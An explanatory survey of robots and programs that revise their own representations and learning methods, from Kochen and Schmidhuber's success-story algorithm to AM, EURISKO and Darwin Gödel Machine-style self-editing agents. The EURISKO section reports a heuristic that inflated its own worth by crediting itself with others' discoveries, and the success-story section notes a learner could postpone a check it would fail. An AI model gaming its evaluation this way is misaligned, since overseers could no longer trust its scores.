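Distance makes it harder to help a robot in trouble. Chaput (2004), in *The Constructivist Learning Architecture*, gave the example of Mars rovers. A signal took about 10 minutes each way, so a command to stop at the edge of a cliff would arrive 20 minutes too late. The robot's body may also change. If a knock pushes the camera to one side, everything the robot has learned about its pictures becomes slightly wrong.

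A bad revision does more harm to a robot than to most programs. Engineers can restart a program that has ruined its own update rule, but a robot beyond their reach has to keep using the ruined rule unless it can undo the change itself.

### Two definitions of learning

*Learning In Autonomous Robots* contrasts two definitions of learning. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, defined learning in terms of an internal change in representation. Ten years later, Leslie Kaelbling, who works on robot learning, measured it by an external change in behaviour and treated the learner as part of its environment. Her definition reflects what researchers had since learned from experiments with physical robots.

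After its first slow trip down the east corridor, the hospital robot raised the corridor's stored time but kept going east. Its representation had changed but its behaviour had not, so it had learned by Simon's definition but not yet by Kaelbling's.

Behaviour can also change without any change inside the learner. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, described a classic experiment in which infants learn where objects are and become biased towards reaching for one place. The bias grows stronger the more often they have reached there, but it disappears if the experimenter attaches a weight to the infant's arm or if the infant is upright instead of sitting. The weight presumably taught the infant nothing about where the object was. Pfeifer and Scheier concluded that the bias comes from the dynamics of reaching and not from a stored decision.

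An engineer needs both definitions. The hospital cares about deliveries, and anyone can count them, but they may rise because of a new tyre or an empty corridor. A change in the robot's files is certainly a change in the robot, but it may never improve its deliveries.

### Revising the description of the world

In *Representations and Algorithms for Cognitive Learning*, Kochen (1974) designed a learner that revises its representations and picks its own problems. Most AI programs of the time solved problems that a user had stated precisely. Kochen expected a computer would need to recognise and pose problems for itself only if it had to function as an autonomous robot.

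His main example came from the novel *The Ugly American*, in which two men have to raise water from one rice terrace to the next without electric motors or imported machinery. They realise that a bicycle and its rider can drive a pump. A learner can represent this solution only if its description of the world includes a variable for whether a bicycle is being used for transport or for pumping. Without that variable, it would not find the solution however long it searched its options.

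Kochen defined a problem as a state in which the learner has a real choice and from which some path leads through two successive improvements or two successive declines, making it a hidden opportunity or a hidden trap. His smallest example has four states, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. From state 1, the learner can move to state 2 or state 3. State 2 leads to state 4, and the learner can stay in state 3 or state 4 indefinitely. A learner that always chooses the best next state goes to state 3 and collects 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 over ten steps, counting the first. A learner that accepts the lower value of state 2 to reach state 4 collects 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35. State 1 is a problem because the learner has a choice there and the path through state 2 to state 4 improves twice.

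The learner describes its world with hypotheses in an internal language. Each hypothesis has a weight that depends on how often observations have confirmed or refuted it and on how useful it is for choosing actions. Kochen distinguished four levels at which the representation can shift:

1. The weights of the existing hypotheses change.
2. The learner adds new hypotheses, which may contradict the old ones.
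3. It replaces the whole set of hypotheses but keeps the language.
4. It changes the language, for example by adding a new predicate.

STABB worked at the fourth level when it gave LEX the term "odd integer".

The algorithm that forms, tests and revises the hypotheses stays the same at all four levels. Kochen asked whether such an algorithm could eventually learn to represent itself, and thought results in logic suggested limits. Those limits concern how well a learner can foresee the results of its own reasoning. Storing a description of itself is easier, since a Gödel machine starts with its own code.

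A more practical problem is that a robot's hypotheses affect the evidence it keeps. To save memory, Kochen's learner may erase the observations behind a well-confirmed hypothesis, a risk he acknowledged. Unlike a program that can reload a stored data set, a robot cannot repeat last year's trips to recover lost observations. Kochen also described a trap in which someone with low self-esteem drinks, and the consequences confirm their low opinion of themselves. Similarly, a robot that wrongly believes the east corridor is slow will avoid it and may never discover the mistake. Kochen tested two parts of the design in greatly simplified programs, but not in a physical robot.

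### A model of the robot's own body

A robot can also revise its representation of itself. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by moving and comparing its sensor readings with the predictions of several candidate models of its body. It chose movements for which the models made different predictions, so that each trial would rule out as many models as possible. Lu's query-making learner reduced the number of queries it needed in a similar way. The robot then used its best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different gait.

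Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson extended the idea in 2025. Their robots learned to predict their own shape and movement from a short video of themselves, without engineers supplying a description of the joints. The robots used these predictions to plan movements, detect damage and recover from it.

This work strongly supports revising representations. A damaged leg changes the effect of many motor commands at once. A robot that has only learned habits must relearn each one by trial and error, risking a fall each time. A robot with a model of its body can correct the model after a few movements and then try out thousands of gaits in simulation. This works only if the model includes whatever has changed. If the floor is wet and the model has no term for friction, the robot may change the length of a simulated leg to explain the slipping and then plan a worse gait.

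Correcting the self-model changes how the robot walks, but the method for fitting models to sensor readings stays as it was.

### Changing the data instead of the learner

Pfeifer and Scheier argued that researchers who try to improve the learning algorithm often overlook an easier solution. By moving, a robot can produce data from which even a simple algorithm can learn.

Suppose the hospital robot has to tell wide pillars from narrow ones. A pillar 0.5 metres across, seen from 1 metre from its centre, fills an angle of about 29 degrees, and so does a pillar 1 metre across seen from 2 metres. The robot therefore can't determine the width from any single picture and would have to combine the angle with the distance. Pfeifer and Scheier call this a type 2 problem, in which the useful regularity does not appear directly in the sensory data.

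Now suppose the robot drives around each pillar at 0.3 metres per second, always 0.5 metres from its surface. It circles the narrow pillar at a radius of 0.75 metres, turning at about 23 degrees per second. It circles the wide one at a radius of 1 metre, turning at about 17 degrees per second. These turning rates are the same wherever the robot starts its circle. The turning rate alone is now enough to distinguish the two kinds of pillar, which makes this a type 1 problem. According to Pfeifer and Scheier, this kind of interaction can make a learning task easier by orders of magnitude.

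They also pointed out that behaviour depends on the body as much as on the program. Their example is a group of small robots, the Didabots, in an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes. Each robot turns away from anything it senses on its left or right. After about 20 minutes, most of the cubes are in a few clusters or along the wall. The robots have no representation of cubes or clusters. They push a cube when it lies straight ahead, where their sensors miss it. If an engineer moves the sensors to the front, robots running the same program mostly avoid the cubes.

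A simple program can therefore produce behaviour that seems to need an elaborate one. Simon himself had made this point with an ant whose winding path across a beach is due more to the pebbles in its way than to any complexity in the ant. Pfeifer and Scheier added that an ant 100 times larger, following the same rules, would walk almost straight.

By this argument, the hospital robot should change how it moves before changing what it stores, but it still needs to store something. Pfeifer and Scheier quoted a definition by Allen Newell, on which a representation lets someone work out what would happen "when the originals are not available". The robot needs such a representation when it chooses between two corridors from inside a lift, because it cannot see either of them and driving in circles would not help. If the engineers have not built in circling, the robot must also find that movement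 by trial and error, which brings back the shortage of trials.

### What to build in and what to leave open

Animals also have few trials, and they seem to manage by learning only certain things. Bryson, in *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, reviewed the evidence to decide what Cog, a humanoid robot then under development at MIT, should have to learn. In one experiment, rats drank strange-tasting water while lights flashed or a buzzer sounded. Rats that later became ill from the water avoided the taste afterwards but not the lights or noise. Rats that received an electric shock when they drank avoided the lights and noise but not the taste. Each group learned the kind of connection that matters in nature, where poison often has a taste and sudden pain often has a visible or audible cause.

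Bryson divided a robot's abilities into three classes:

- *Provided learning* comes from the designers and never changes during the robot's life. It includes the hardware and any software that stores nothing from experience.
- *Required learning* adjusts particular settings in narrow ways, as when a robot calibrates its sensors.
- *Open learning* uses general methods to add new skills and reactions.

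Bryson uses "learning" for any process that gives an agent a new behaviour, including evolution and engineering. She also reports that some researchers think individuals learn only what evolution cannot settle in advance. An engineer who applied this view would give a robot a large fixed core and little scope for open learning. Learning theory supports the same choice when data are scarce, because a learner with a strong inductive bias needs fewer examples.

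Chaput objected to relying on engineers to foresee faults, because special code for each one would sit unused most of the time and some faults would still be unexpected. He drew instead on how infants learn. They build complex perceptions on top of simple ones, and when a situation overwhelms the complex ones, they fall back on the simpler ones rather than failing completely.

Chaput's Constructivist Learning Architecture copies this arrangement using self-organising maps, networks that sort their inputs so that similar ones activate neighbouring units. The lowest maps learn from the senses, and higher maps learn from the activity of the maps below them. Chaput first used the architecture to model how infants come to see a collision as the cause of the struck object's movement. In the model, a lower level responded to the components of the scene and a higher level to the causal relation.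 He then used the architecture to control a robot that learned to forage from delayed rewards and recovered after damage to its visual system.

In the hospital, a low-level map might show that something is close on the left, and a higher-level map might show that a trolley is approaching. If the camera were knocked, the robot's trolley category might become unreliable, but the robot could still avoid nearby objects while it rebuilt that category.

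This architecture revises more than Kochen's learner does. It adds new layers of representation and changes which layer guides the robot's actions. However, each map organises itself by a procedure the designers chose, so the robot cannot replace a poor learning method with a better one. Falling back to an earlier stage is useful only if that stage still works. If the knock also affects the lowest maps, the robot has to relearn from the bottom.

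### Keeping only the changes that pay

A robot that can edit its learning method needs a way to tell when an edit has made things worse. Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on this problem before he designed the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) presents a rule for accepting edits that requires no proofs or separate validation data. The rule is meant for a learner with a single life, whose clock never restarts.

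The learner's policy gives the probability of each possible action. Some of these actions change the policy, so the way the learner modifies itself is part of what it can modify. Before each change, the learner saves the old values. From time to time, it stops for a check, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the average reward per step since the latest checkpoint that still stands.
2. Calculate the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of life if there is none.
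3. If the more recent average is higher, keep all the remaining changes, record a new checkpoint and carry on.
4. Otherwise, restore the policy as it was at the latest checkpoint, delete that checkpoint and return to the first step.

If no checkpoints remain, the learner records a new one and carries on.

Suppose the hospital robot has reached time 100 with a total reward of 20. It made one change at time 40, when its total was 5, and another at time 80, when its total was 16. Each change came right after a checkpoint.

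| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Change at 40 | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Change at 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

The robot has earned 0.20 per step since the change at step 80, which is less than the 0.25 it has earned since the change at step 40, so the robot undoes the later change. It then compares the 0.25 with the 0.20 it has earned over its whole life, and keeps the earlier change. After any check, the average since each surviving checkpoint is higher than the average since the one before it. Schmidhuber and colleagues call this a success story.

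The average since time 40 includes everything the robot earned after later changes, so if the first change makes later ones more useful, it gets credit for that. The rule therefore measures how early learning affects later learning, which a comparison of two predictors on the same test data would not show.

A robot with one life has only one history to learn from, so it has very little evidence for each change. The robot in the example earned 4 units in its last 20 steps, and with 2 more it would have kept the change at 80. Schmidhuber and colleagues accepted this limitation and compensated for it by never making the decision to keep a change final. A change that passes one check must also pass the next, and the learner may later repeat a change it has undone.

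The checking procedure and the saved values belong to the fixed core, but the policy can influence when a check happens. This is useful if a change needs time to produce benefits, but it also lets a learner postpone a check it would fail. In the experiment with self-editing policies, the researchers limited such delays by running a check after every fifth reward following a series of changes.

### Mazes and self-editing policies

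Schmidhuber and colleagues first added the rule to a learner that searched for programs to steer an agent through a simulated maze. Whenever a program reached its goal, the learner raised the probabilities of that program's instructions. The agent had to find four goals, then five, six and seven, with ten rounds for each set.

The learner needed about 1.82 million steps for the whole series without the undo rule and 0.87 million with it, using the best settings for each version. Searching for the seven goals once, without learning anything from earlier goals, took 27.8 million steps. With the undo rule, the learner also solved every task at every learning rate the researchers tried, whereas without it only low rates worked when the learner carried its experience from one set of goals to the next.

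The rule helped most after the fifth goal. The learner had come to favor the shortest program for that goal too strongly, and it went a long time without finding the next one. The rule then undid several changes, making a jump instruction more likely again. This helped because the best program for the sixth goal needed an extra jump. By the end, 63 changes to the policy remained, compared with 996 in the version that never undid any.

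Carrying everything forward still had a drawback. A variant that wiped the learner's probabilities whenever the set of goals changed needed more steps over the whole series, 1.05 million, but fewer in the final round of each set, about 6,200 in total against 9,900 without wiping. A robot that cannot start afresh may keep some habits that were useful only for its earlier tasks.

In another experiment, the policy did its own learning. It chose instructions such as add, subtract, multiply and "increase this probability", the last of which was its only way to change itself. The tasks were to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z. After about 100 million attempts, the learner could compute the eighth power almost perfectly, with a program that made two subtractions and squared the result three times. By then it had changed itself about 500,000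 times, and only about 200 of those changes survived.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would have needed 10¹⁷ attempts at the hardest function. This comparison favors the learner, which, unlike random search, worked up to that function through easier ones. They did not compare the learner with one that trained on the same functions but had a fixed learning method. The learner used its self-modifying instruction much more often early in life than near the end, when it had little left to learn. This suggests that it was adjusting how it learned, but the researchers acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much.

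All these learners ran in simulations, and the agent in the maze returned to its starting point before each new program. At 100 trips a day, the hospital robot would need more than 2,700 years to make 100 million attempts. In another simulation, two agents learned to fetch keys and open doors for each other, and cut the average length of a trial by a factor of 60. They needed 130,000 trials, which would take the robot three and a half years at that rate.

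Bossens later combined the rule with a neural network and tested the result in mazes without episodes or resets. His learner could decide when to consult the network, which parts of it to change and which experiences to pursue as goals. It learned to avoid corridors and rooms where a standard deep-learning system got stuck. A self-editing policy without the network performed poorly, so in these mazes the learner needed a good way to represent what it saw as well as the ability to edit its own learning.

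### When rewards change for other reasons

The success-story algorithm evaluates a change by all the reward that follows it. This is reasonable if the robot's own learning is the main influence on its reward, but in a hospital, busy and quiet periods can also affect reward.

In the example, the robot had earned 5 units in the 40 steps before its first change, or 0.125 per step. At any later time t, with total reward R, the change at 40 survives its comparison with the whole life if

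(R − 5)/(t − 40) > R/t

which simplifies to R/t > 0.125. Suppose a ward closes after time 100 and the robot earns nothing more. Its total stays at 20, so the lifetime average falls to 0.125 at time 160. At the next check, the robot undoes a change that had doubled its earnings, although the change had nothing to do with the closure.

The robot could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the hospital had become busier at time 80, the robot might have reached a total of 24 by time 100. It would then have earned 0.40 per step since the second change and about 0.32 since the first, and kept a change that might be useless.

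Schmidhuber and colleagues had warned that the algorithm makes little sense if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. Bossens examined learners that move between tasks with different typical rewards. He found that they forget useful changes when they switch to a poorly paid task, and accept poor ones too eagerly when they switch to a well-paid one. His Lifelong Success Story Algorithm corrects for this by comparing each task with its own past. For task i, let V be the reward per step since a change and B the usual reward per step for that task. The score of the change is the sum over all tasks of

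wᵢ(Vᵢ − Bᵢ)

where the weight wᵢ reflects the importance of the task. Suppose the robot usually earns 0.30 per step by day and 0.10 at night, and that after a change it earns 0.32 by day and 0.15 at night. With both weights at 1, the change scores 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The original algorithm could undo the same change if the robot made it in the evening, because the next few hours would bring in only 0.15 per step.

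Bossens also corrected a timing problem. If the robot starts timing a change when it makes the change rather than at the preceding check, the next comparison leaves out the time in between. A run of bad luck during that time can make a new series of changes look better than it is. His version makes a new change immediately after every check, so no time is left out.

He proved that after each check, the most recent surviving series of changes has the highest score of all those still stored. The algorithm therefore finds the best-scoring point in its own records, but the proof does not guarantee that the robot will earn more in future.

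Bossens tested the correction by letting learners adjust a neural network's learning rate and how often it tried random actions. Each learner faced 18 tasks in sequence over 90 million steps, and he repeated the test 18 times.

| Learner | Average reward per step | Surviving changes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 0.016 | – |
| Original algorithm | 0.015 | 20 |
| Corrected, plain differences | 0.019 | 1,405 |
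| Corrected, differences scaled by their usual spread | 0.017 | 1,810 |

The differences in reward were not statistically significant, but the correction did remove the fault it targeted. Under the original algorithm, the number of stored changes tended to rise at the start of a higher-reward task and fall at the start of a lower-reward one, with a correlation of 0.63. Under the corrected versions, the correlation was slightly negative.

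Bossens took the larger number of surviving changes as a sign that the learner had built up and kept more knowledge. But a more lenient rule would also keep more changes, useful or not, and his direct measures of forgetting showed no clear difference between the two algorithms. The test also limited how much self-modification could help, because the learners could edit only two numbers.

The correction requires someone to tell the robot which task it is doing. The correction also cannot distinguish a bad change from a general decline in reward. As the robot's wheels wear out, its reward falls in every task, so its recent changes tend to look worse than they are.

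The robot could deal with wear by tossing a coin before each trip to choose between the old and new settings. Worn wheels and busy corridors would then affect both settings about equally, and the difference in reward would be due to the change. This would work less well for an update rule than for a speed setting, which has no effect once the trip is over. Both rules would update the same map, so each would start from times that the other had stored. The robot could keep a separate map for each rule, but then each map would be updated from only half of the trips.

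## What happened when programs could edit their own learning methods?

A program that works on mathematics or computer code can often test a change in minutes, whereas the hospital robot may need weeks of trips. Most learners that edit their own methods have therefore been software rather than robots. Two of the earliest were AM and EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s.

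### Heuristics that revise heuristics

AM looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. It started with just over 100 concepts, mostly about sets, and about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Each concept included a short definition in Lisp, and AM created new concepts by altering these definitions. In this way it arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and the claim that every number has a unique factorisation into primes.

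AM could edit its concepts, but its heuristics stayed as Lenat had written them. The heuristics scored each new concept for interest, and AM spent more time on those that scored well. The only outside measure was whether people found the results mathematically worthwhile. After its early successes, AM produced fewer and fewer good concepts. Lenat thought its heuristics suited sets and simple arithmetic but not the concepts it had moved on to. He therefore thought his next program would have to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

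EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as its concepts, so a heuristic for improving things that rarely worked could operate on another heuristic, or on itself. The Lisp interpreter stayed fixed. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic helped create something valuable, and EURISKO favoured heuristics with a high worth. Its best-known test was a science-fiction war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Lenat entered EURISKO's fleets in an American national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. He guided the program throughout and claimed about 60% of the credit.

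The numerical worth of EURISKO's heuristics was easy to exploit. One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum without contributing anything, by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of their creators. Another proposed deleting every heuristic the program had made, but EURISKO happened to delete that one early on.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. For example, a Lisp program can check whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same check to the rest of each list. AM got from lists to numbers by making a small change to such a program, deleting the comparison of first items. The edited program checks only whether both lists run out at the same time, which means that they have the same length.

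Heuristics in Lisp were much longer, and a small change usually made them useless. Lenat had more success after he divided each heuristic into many short entries, such as one for when to use it and one for what it should do, so that a change to one entry was more likely to make sense. The way EURISKO represented its heuristics therefore limited how well it could revise them.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned AM's record in the same year. They could not tell from the published accounts how much the program had discovered through general heuristics and how much Lenat had built into special-purpose code. Nobody had run AM with and without particular heuristics to find out.

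### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In most neural networks, a training procedure adjusts the weights and then leaves them fixed. In 1993 Schmidhuber proposed a network with extra connections through which it could read and change its own weights while it ran. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a practical design. A single table of numbers, the matrix W, processes each input and also determines how W changes.

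Apart from some rescaling of the inputs, each step works as follows:

1. Multiply W by the input x. The result has four parts: an output y, a key k, a query q and a number β.
2. Multiply W by the key and by the query, which gives the matrix's present responses to both.
3. Replace W with W′ = W + σ(β)(Wq − Wk)kᵀ.

The function σ converts β into a learning rate between 0 and 1. Multiplying the correction by kᵀ spreads it over the matrix so that the matrix's response to the key moves towards its response to the query. This update has the same form as the rule w := w + h(x − w), except that W determines the learning rate, the target and where to make the correction.

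Suppose the matrix has two columns. The input (1, 0) reads the first column, and (0, 1) reads the second. When (1, 0) arrives, the key is (1, 0) and the query is (0, 1), so the update moves the first column towards the second. β is 0, which gives a learning rate of 0.5, so the first column moves halfway.

| Part of the matrix | First column | Second column | First column after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
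| Output | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Key | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Query | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| β | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The next time the network receives the same input, it will output 3 instead of 2, and its learning rate will be 0.73 instead of 0.5. The first column is both a representation, because it stores the network's response to this input, and part of a process, because it controls the next update. The key and query are now equal, so Wq − Wk is 0 and this input will not change the matrix again unless a different input changes it first. A network of this kind can therefore switch off its own learning without an explicit rule for doing so.

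The matrix can change all its entries, but not the formula or the division into four parts. No rule accepts or rejects the changes while the network runs. Selection happens earlier, when an ordinary, fixed training procedure outside the network adjusts the initial matrix. According to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), this initial matrix is the only thing the procedure adjusts in such a layer, and it encodes the "seed self-modification algorithm", the starting point for the network's later changes to itself.

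Irie and colleagues tested the design on tasks that give the learner only a few examples and on computer-generated game environments. They reported competitive performance, which is evidence that the method is practical but not that it beats learners with a fixed update rule. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* builds a continual learner from the same matrix, with separate learning rates for the output, key, query and β blocks.

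*Nested Learning* (2025) generalises the approach by describing a learning system as a set of optimisation problems, some inside others, each with its own stream of information. The paper's model, HOPE, combines a module that learns its own update algorithm with a memory whose parts change at different speeds. The abstract reports promising results in language modelling, continual learning and reasoning over long texts.

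A successor, *VisionHOPE* (2026), describes the self-modifying module as five linked memories. One stores content, two produce keys and values, one sets the learning rate and one controls how much to retain. When the researchers applied the module to images, unrestricted self-modification was unstable, so they added a scheme to control the step size.

A rule of this kind can become unstable. If the target stays the same, each correction multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηK, where η is the learning rate and K is the squared length of the key. If η is 0.5 and K is 1, the error halves. If K is 6 instead, the factor is −2, so the error changes sign and doubles in size. In a self-modifying network, the larger error can also affect the next key and learning rate.

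### An archive of agents that edit their own code

Language models that can write programs gave researchers another way to build self-editing agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early example, Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while running. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined self-editing with an archive of earlier versions. Tests replaced the proofs that the original Gödel machine required.

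The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
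3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and then on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The acceptance rule does not require a child to score higher than its parent. A weak child may contain a feature that becomes useful several generations later. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

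The agents could edit their prompts, tools and working methods, but not the language model, the tests, the rules of the archive or how the system picked parents. Over 80 rounds, they learned to view selected lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues measured the results on SWE-bench, where an agent must fix problems in real software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

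| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive, always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The full system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, and a version with a fixed improver gained 19. Self-editing therefore accounts for at most 11 points of the gain, and it achieved almost nothing without an archive. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they give a single figure for each reduced version in their comparison.

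The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence of whether the agents became better at editing. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the initial agent made every edit.

The gains on the test tasks were partly a result of selection, because the highest-scoring of 80 agents was probably also lucky, like the best of the hospital robot's 1,000 update rules. The initial agent solved 14.0% of tasks on the subset of the Polyglot benchmark and 14.2% on the full benchmark. The chosen agent solved 38.0% and 30.7%. Most of the 24-point improvement on the subset therefore remained on the full benchmark, but the 16.5-point improvement there is the better estimate.

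The changes also helped on other tasks and with other models, though unevenly. An agent that had developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the initial agent. But the agent that had developed on Polyglot with o3-mini gained little there when it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% against the initial agent's 35.6%, a difference of about three of the 225 tasks. Some of its changes may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have.

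A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their best agent performed worse than the best proprietary systems of the time, and they left retraining the language model to future work.

### Choosing the parent and the evidence

An agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. Wenyi Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 26 of 40. A has the higher score, but A and its descendants have together solved 32% of their tasks, compared with 60% for B and its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B. It chooses partly at random, so an agent can still be selected when it and its descendants have had few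 tests.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew every family's true potential could imitate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that potential from a limited number of tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this method of choosing agents and changed the evidence that an agent uses when it edits itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it

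- two of its own attempts at different tasks, so that it can look for a common weakness, or
- its attempt and another agent's attempt at the same task, so that it can look for a useful method.

A simplified model shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose each task depends on four features of the agent's program. One failed task depends on features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another on 3, 4, 5 and 6. If a single fault caused both failures, it must be in feature 3 or 4. An agent that picks one of these two at random has a 1/2 chance of finding the fault, instead of the 1/4 chance it would have from one failure alone. Liu and colleagues proved that comparisons raise the chance of a successful repair in a model of this kind, provided the evidence is sound. But if feature 1 caused the first failure and feature 6 the second, the comparison would direct the agent to two features that work.

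They compared the two systems with the same language model, 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

| Test | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after training on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after training on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

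The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in both systems. The systems differed by only three tasks out of 60 on the SWE-bench subset, but by much more on Polyglot. The agent also did better on two benchmarks it had not trained on.

Removing either kind of comparison sharply lowered the score on Polyglot, to 79.7% without comparisons of an agent's own attempts and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. The 74.6% is below the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind, but this may be due to chance because Liu and colleagues did few independent runs. The ablation therefore suggests that both kinds of comparison help, but does not reliably show how much each contributes.

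### Making the improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turned an agent's test results into an instruction for the next edit. This suited coding agents, because an agent that gets better at coding is likely to get better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry may not help an agent edit itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the agent that performs tasks and the agent that makes edits (the improver) into one program that can rewrite any part of itself. The improver decides what to change, so changing it affects later changes. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method for selecting parent agents in the main experiments. Every new agent went into the archive, but those that failed a short test got a score of 0 on the remaining tasks.

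The researchers tested the system on predicting whether conferences had accepted particular research papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed initial improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
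| Editable improver, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The editable improver did significantly better than the fixed initial one on both tasks, but its lead over the version people had customised was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports making a poor improver editable, though it does not show that a learned improver is better than one engineers have adapted to the task.

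The initial scores of 0 are also misleading. When predicting whether papers were accepted, the first agent scored 0 because it did not give its answers in the required format. If about half the papers were accepted, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so much of the improvement from 0 to 0.710 may come from learning to format answers correctly.

The system built a record of past scores and a memory for conclusions. In one note, it wrote that generation 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, while generation 64 was more balanced and scored 61%. It tried to combine their strengths, but a later version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next edit tightened the criteria again.

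Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improver had learned something general by moving it to another task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept the improver fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

| What they transferred | Improvement in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the agent that performs tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the improver | 0.620 |
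| Both | 0.630 |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a program learned a better way to improve programs. Transferring only the improver separates its effect from the effect of a better starting agent. But the initial grader again scored 0 because of its answer format, so the test partly measures whether an improver can find and fix that problem.

The benefit also shrank with time. When the improver could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system reached 0.640 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.610 when it started from the initial agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred improver helped the system improve faster at first, but there is little evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

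### An agent that changes its search while searching

The systems above change an agent between tests and compare many versions. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a single agent that keeps revising itself while it works on one problem. Organon searches for computer programs that solve a scientific or engineering task well. It generates candidates, keeps the promising ones and uses them to produce more.

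Organon can edit the whole search procedure, including how it chooses parents, which candidates it keeps, which measurements it takes and how it instructs its helpers. It can also edit its memory and its own instructions. It cannot change the task, the official scoring program or the limit of 100 candidates. The agent decides how many candidates to try before it reviews the results. It then uses its own judgement of the results so far to decide whether to keep its present method, change it, or undo an earlier change without losing the candidates and records it has collected.

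On ten programming-contest problems, Organon scored 2,478.6 on average, compared with 2,056.3 for EvoX, the strongest of three other search systems. It also produced the fastest program on three of four tasks involving code for graphics processors, but had the best result on only one of three mathematics problems. All four systems used the same main language model and the same limit on candidates, but they may have done different amounts of work between candidates. Testing each chosen program three times reduced measurement error, but does not show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

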